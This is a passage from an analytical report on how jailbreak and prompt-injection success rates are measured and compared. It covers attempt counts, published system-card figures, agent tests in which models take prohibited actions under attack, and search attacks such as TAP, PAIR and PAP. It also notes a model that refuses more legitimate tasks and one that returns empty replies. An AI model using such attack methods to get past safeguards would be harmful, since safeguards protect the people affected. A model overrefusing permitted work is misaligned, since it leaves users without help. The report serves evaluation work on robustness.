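This last advantage holds for attacks that make every attempt in the same way, such as best-of-N sampling. An adaptive attacker will plan differently for five calls than for 500. The first five calls of a long search may not show how well the best five-call attack would do, so a tester interested in small k has to design an attack for that many calls.

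Those who favor a small k reply that a hosted service will cut the attacker off long before the thousandth attempt. Such a limit can make a real difference on well-defended models. *Diagnose Before You Refine* reports that its own attack, JSB, had a success rate of 14% on Claude Haiku 5.5 with 5 calls and 31% with 40. On five open models, a ten-call limit would have given almost no protection, because JSB's average success rate was already 84.4% with 10 calls and rose only to 86.8% with 40.

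*ContextualJailbreak* found a similar plateau. Its attack had mostly broken Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B within 10 attempts, and going to 20 hardly helped. Against OpenAI's gpt-oss models, most of the gains came between 10 and 50 attempts, and further attempts helped little. This plateau may not apply to other attacks, since best-of-N sampling kept succeeding on new requests well beyond 1,000 attempts.

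For a hosted model, the disagreement is largely about q. If the ban model is right, the chance of success before a ban is an average of ASR@k over the number of attempts an account might last:

Σ q(1 − q)^(k−1) × ASR@k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

If each attempt has a probability q = 5% of getting the account banned, only 0.6% of accounts survive 100 attempts, so ASR@1,000 is almost useless for estimating the risk from one account. At q = 0.1%, 90% survive 100 attempts and 37% survive 1,000, so a test that stopped at ten attempts would miss most of the risk.

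A small k is justified only if the provider effectively limits how many attempts an attacker can make. A developer who wants to rely on ASR@10 should be able to show that its limits stop attackers after about ten attempts, even if they open new accounts. Without that evidence, a larger k is the safer assumption. No provider can enforce a limit on downloaded weights, so the only reason to use a small k for them is that it requires less testing.

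## What do published robustness figures report, and when can they be compared?

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on how it tested the model. Anthropic's cards cover harmful requests from the user separately from prompt injections, which reach an AI agent through material it reads. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's latest card section by section, with harmful requests under safeguards and harmlessness and prompt injections under agentic safety.

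A model can get better at resisting prompt injection and worse at resisting harmful requests. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the model's robustness to prompt injection had improved.

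### Prompt injection, by number of attempts

Anthropic has published success rates for prompt injection along with the number of attempts. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) gives rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts per scenario, where a scenario corresponds to a request in a jailbreak test. The table also includes published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column shows what the ASR@k formula would give if p were the same in every scenario.

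| Model | Attempts | Reported success rate | If every scenario had the same p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

Attackers needed 100 attempts per scenario to reach a 63% success rate on Opus 4.5, and 15 to reach 20% on GPT-5.6 Sol. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, they would have needed about 21 and 7.

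This gap would appear if scenarios varied in difficulty or if attempts failed for a shared reason. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the Opus 4.5 scenarios and no chance in the rest. The formula then gives 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, very close to the published figures. But three figures are too few to confirm this explanation. If it is right, 1,000 attempts would still break only 63% of scenarios. If the unbroken share instead shrank by the same factor from 100 to 1,000 attempts as it did from 10 to 100, 1,000 attempts would break about 79%.

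Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The per-attempt rate could be as low as 0.13%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable, or as high as 2.0%, if attacks succeed every time in the same few scenarios.

Other models' results are harder to compare. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's attack success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios as 0.1% for one attempt and "near-zero" for 100. If the 0.1% is an average over the 19 scenarios and attempts are independent, attacks should succeed in at least 4.5% of scenarios within 100 attempts. "Near-zero" may mean a few percent, or the benchmark may average over units smaller than scenarios.

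The same summary puts Opus 4.6 at about 18% on one attempt, nearly four times the figure for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been more vulnerable, but a stronger set of attacks or a misread chart could also explain the difference. Results in later cards are also hard to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but used a new benchmark for part of the assessment. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls that model's result the best yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark, but this ranking doesn't show how large the gap is between Mythos 5 and older models tested on other attacks.

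### Rates without an attempt count

According to Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct injection. Indirect injection is what this report calls prompt injection. In direct injection, the conflicting instructions come straight from the user, so the 99.99% figure doesn't measure robustness to prompt injection.

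If 97.13% is the share of single attempts that failed, the per-attempt success rate is 2.87%. With 100 attempts at each scenario, an attacker might break as few as 2.87% of scenarios if the same ones always break, or as many as 95% if all are equally vulnerable.

The range can be too wide to show which of two models is easier to break. Gray Swan's tracker reports that attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeed 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. With ten attempts per request, the success rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 13% for Astra and from 5.7% to 44% for Gemini. Gemini is probably easier to break in ten attempts, but the ranges overlap, so the single-attempt rates aren't enough to prove it.

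A figure can be ambiguous even when it comes with an attempt count. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the share of all attempts that succeeded, in which case up to 56% of scenarios might have broken within the 200 attempts. It could also be the share of scenarios that broke at least once, and then the per-attempt rate could be as low as 0.002%.

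The same problem affects claims about individual safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". A case could be a single prompt or every version of a request, and only blocking every version would stop an attacker who keeps trying.

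### Harmful requests, by length of conversation

Anthropic tests how its models respond to harmful requests in single-turn and multi-turn conversations. A single-turn test sends one message and judges the response, so its result is a per-attempt rate. A multi-turn test continues the conversation over several messages. The Opus 5 card describes the model's multi-turn behavior as in line with Opus 4.8's, and reports fewer failed and borderline responses in a new multi-turn test on election integrity.

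Multi-turn results and results for multiple attempts measure different things. In the ASR@k formula, each attempt starts afresh, but in a conversation, the model's context includes its earlier refusals and the user's replies to them. A developer who tests thousands of long conversations may still have no estimate of how often someone would succeed by starting the same conversation 100 times.

A published rate also depends on the system prompt and safeguards around the model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The jailbreak success rate for malware requests could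 therefore be much lower for Fable than for Mythos without any difference in training.

### Ten runs of the same conversation

Outside researchers have repeated whole conversations. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as agents that handle files, approvals and other office tasks. They combined 35 scenarios with 22 families of attack, leaving out combinations that made no sense, such as exploiting an expired approval in a task that requires none. They ran each combination up to ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent did something prohibited in at least one run. The last column is again calculated as if every combination had the same p.

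| Model | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs, same p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 35% | 42% | 51% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 58% | 67% | 75% | practically 100% |

The 13 models rank in the same order after ten runs as after one, so the single-run rate was enough to rank them here. But it exaggerated the differences between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 14 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on one run, and only about seven times as often over ten runs.

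A beta-binomial model with α = 0.057 and β = 1.84 reproduces all four of GPT-5.6 Sol's figures. Under this model, the failure rate would be 13% within 15 runs and 22% within 100. In the prompt-injection test, attackers' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol also started at about 3%, but it reached 20.0% within 15 attempts. The two tests measure different things, so the similar starting rates are a coincidence.

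A run in *BLINDSPOT* is a conversation averaging 14.7 turns, in which a language model plays the user and adapts to what the agent does, so one run already includes a good deal of retrying. GPT-4o failed in 5% of attacks limited to one turn and 22% of full-length ones. When the simulated user couldn't see the agent's replies, the failure rate for full-length attacks fell to 11%.

The overall rate also combines attacks from different sources. Of the 22 attack families, 13 use input from the user, 6 use material from the environment, 5 use material from tools and 4 use material from the agent's memory, with some families using more than one source. The overall rate therefore can't be compared with a developer's figure for harmful requests alone or prompt injection alone.

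Some of the results are inconsistent. In one table, 4% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol ended in a prohibited action after an initial refusal, but in another, only 2% ended in a prohibited action at all. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are 6% and 4%. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and differences of a few points between the best models are weak evidence that one is more robust than another.

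A model with a lower failure rate can also complete fewer legitimate tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did something prohibited in 4% of attacks and Llama-3.3-70B in 7%, but Opus completed only 72% of legitimate tasks, compared with 97% for Llama.

### When one attempt is a whole search

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the largest outside test of recent Claude models on harmful requests. The test used 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm. The first round, in June 2026, covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later round added Fable 5.1. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks in both rounds. When an automatic scorer flagged a response, five judge models from different companies reviewed it, and four of the five had to label it harmful.

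Franco defines the attack success rate as confirmed jailbreaks divided by attempts, but an attempt means something different for each attack.

| Attack | What counts as one attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | A search through a tree of prompts, three levels deep | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | Up to 12 rounds of rewriting in 8 parallel streams | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
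| PAP | One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | One of six fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

With the settings Franco used, a TAP search that starts from one prompt can send up to 24 prompts to the target model, and PAIR can send up to 96. The TAP and PAIR rates are the share of searches in which at least one prompt succeeded, while the PAP and H4RM3L rates are success rates per prompt. The PAIR rates also cover only some of the requests, and different ones for each model. H4RM3L's 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from 46,956 attempts, six for each request. If each success was on a different request, the attack broke 1.0% of requests, six times the published per-prompt rate.

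On Fable 5, at least, TAP seems stronger than PAP even allowing for the extra prompts it tries. About half of TAP's successes came at the first level of its search, so a much shorter search would still have beaten PAP's 0.42%. On Fable 5.1, one rewording did almost as well as the whole search.

Franco's headline figures pool the TAP and PAP attempts, which gives 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. These are averages of two different kinds of rate. An attacker who could use both attacks would care about the share of requests that at least one of them breaks. That share depends on how many requests both attacks break, and the published totals limit it to between 8.5% and 11.5% for Opus 4.8, 5.0% and 5.4% for Fable 5, and 8.8% and 16.4% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 is the most robust anywhere in these ranges, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 could be in either order.

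Their order also depends on how many judges have to agree.

| Judges who call the response harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20.0% of the responses the panel reviewed, and the most lenient, GPT-6 Astra Pro, confirmed 66.5%. Requiring all five judges to agree mostly means requiring Gemini's agreement, so the last row depends as much on Gemini's strictness as on the three targets.

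Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Counting only attempts that got a response, TAP's success rates were 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against TAP comes largely from declining to answer. That may be the correct explanation, but an empty response is still a failed attack, so the unadjusted rate is the right measure of robustness. The adjusted rates also cover a different set of prompts for each model, since they include only the prompts it answered. With PAP the adjustment made little difference, and the rates were 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

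Another possible cause of Fable 5.1's poor result is that Franco changed the attacker between rounds. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the attacks on the first two targets, and a newer 27-billion-parameter one wrote those on Fable 5.1. Franco also changed the scorer that guided TAP and selected which responses went to the panel. The panel confirmed 60% of the TAP responses flagged on Fable 5 and 94% of those flagged on Fable 5.1, so the second scorer was probably stricter and may have missed more real successes.

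Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rate about equally for every attack, but PAP's rate rose 18-fold while TAP's rose less than twofold. TAP's rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. However, an attacker's skill may matter more when it gets one rewording than when it can search, so the new attacker could still have had a large effect. Anthropic's own single-turn tests of the 5.1 model point in the same direction as Franco's, though "somewhat more often" suggests a much smaller increase than 18-fold. Franco hasn't run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would show how much of the increase is due to the target model.

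### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a general test for cases like these. A measured success rate describes one experiment, but people who compare two rates usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that one model is safer than another. The measured rates then serve as estimates of two underlying probabilities, which statisticians call estimands, and the conclusion depends on whether those probabilities can be meaningfully compared.

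To define the underlying probability, a tester needs a threat model with three parts:

- a criterion s, which says what really counts as a successful attack
- a distribution D of harmful requests that the attacker might make
- the conditions C, such as the attacker's knowledge, resources and access to the target model.

The tester also needs a rule for combining attempts. A request P is drawn from D, and the target model gives responses R₁ to R_k. For one attempt, the estimand is the per-attempt rate, the probability that s(R₁) = 1. For k attempts, it is ASR@k, the probability that at least one of s(R₁), …, s(R_k) is 1. Both definitions include the requests, through D, and the criterion, through s.

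Two rates are comparable if the comparison has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the underlying probabilities would support the intended conclusion. Measurement validity means that each measured rate is a good estimate of its underlying probability. A larger sample only reduces random error, so it doesn't help meet either condition.

Robustness figures can't be fairly compared when the attacks had different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues compared 392 responses per prompt from their method with one from GCG, an older method. GCG had produced 500 versions of each prompt but used only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of those versions so that both methods get the same number of attempts.

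A poor choice of requests violates the second condition, because the test set no longer represents D. Chu and colleagues found that requests with no jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. One of those categories was adult content, where many requests asked for ordinary advice that no provider's policy forbids. A model behaved properly when it answered them, but each answer raised its attack success rate.

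The second condition can fail even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, half the attacks on each model succeed and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge counts 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second.

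In one reported case, two judges often mistook a safe style of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. An attack can also cause judging errors, for example by adding meaningless strings that lead the target model to produce irrelevant text, which some judges count as success. Using the same judges throughout, as Franco did, doesn't prevent these errors.

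These conditions apply only when comparing rates. A red team that finds one working jailbreak has shown that the weakness exists, however many attempts it made.

### From 63% to 2%

The published prompt-injection rates for Claude are 63.0% for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. These rates don't meet the first condition for comparison, because one covers 100 attempts and the other 15.

The difference in attempt counts is easy to adjust for. Opus 4.5's rate was 33.6% within 10 attempts, and more attempts can't lower it, so it would have been at least 33.6% within 15. If the attempts are independent given p, it would have been at most 46%, the rate if every scenario is equally vulnerable. The fair comparison is therefore between roughly 34% to 46% and 2.0%, so the difference in attempts, if anything, made the improvement look smaller than it was.

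The scenarios and attacks are more of a problem. Anthropic had adopted a new benchmark for part of its prompt-injection testing by the time of Sonnet 5, and the change from 10 and 100 attempts to 15 suggests that the Opus 5 figure may also come from a different test. If so, the drop reflects changes in D and C as well as in the model. Attacks written against older models could also have stopped working because developers trained on them, in which case 2.0% would be weak evidence of how well the model resists new attacks.

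GPT-5.6 Sol's result is a partial check on the strength of the attacks. If its 20.0% within 15 attempts comes from the same test as Opus 5's 2.0%, the attacks were still strong enough to break another leading model in one scenario out of five. Those two figures would also be the better pair to quote, since their attempt counts match. If both models ran with the safeguards their users get, the figures would show that Opus 5 was about a tenth as vulnerable as GPT-5.6 Sol to those particular attacks within 15 attempts. Neither rate would measure how often the models answer a harmful request from their own user.
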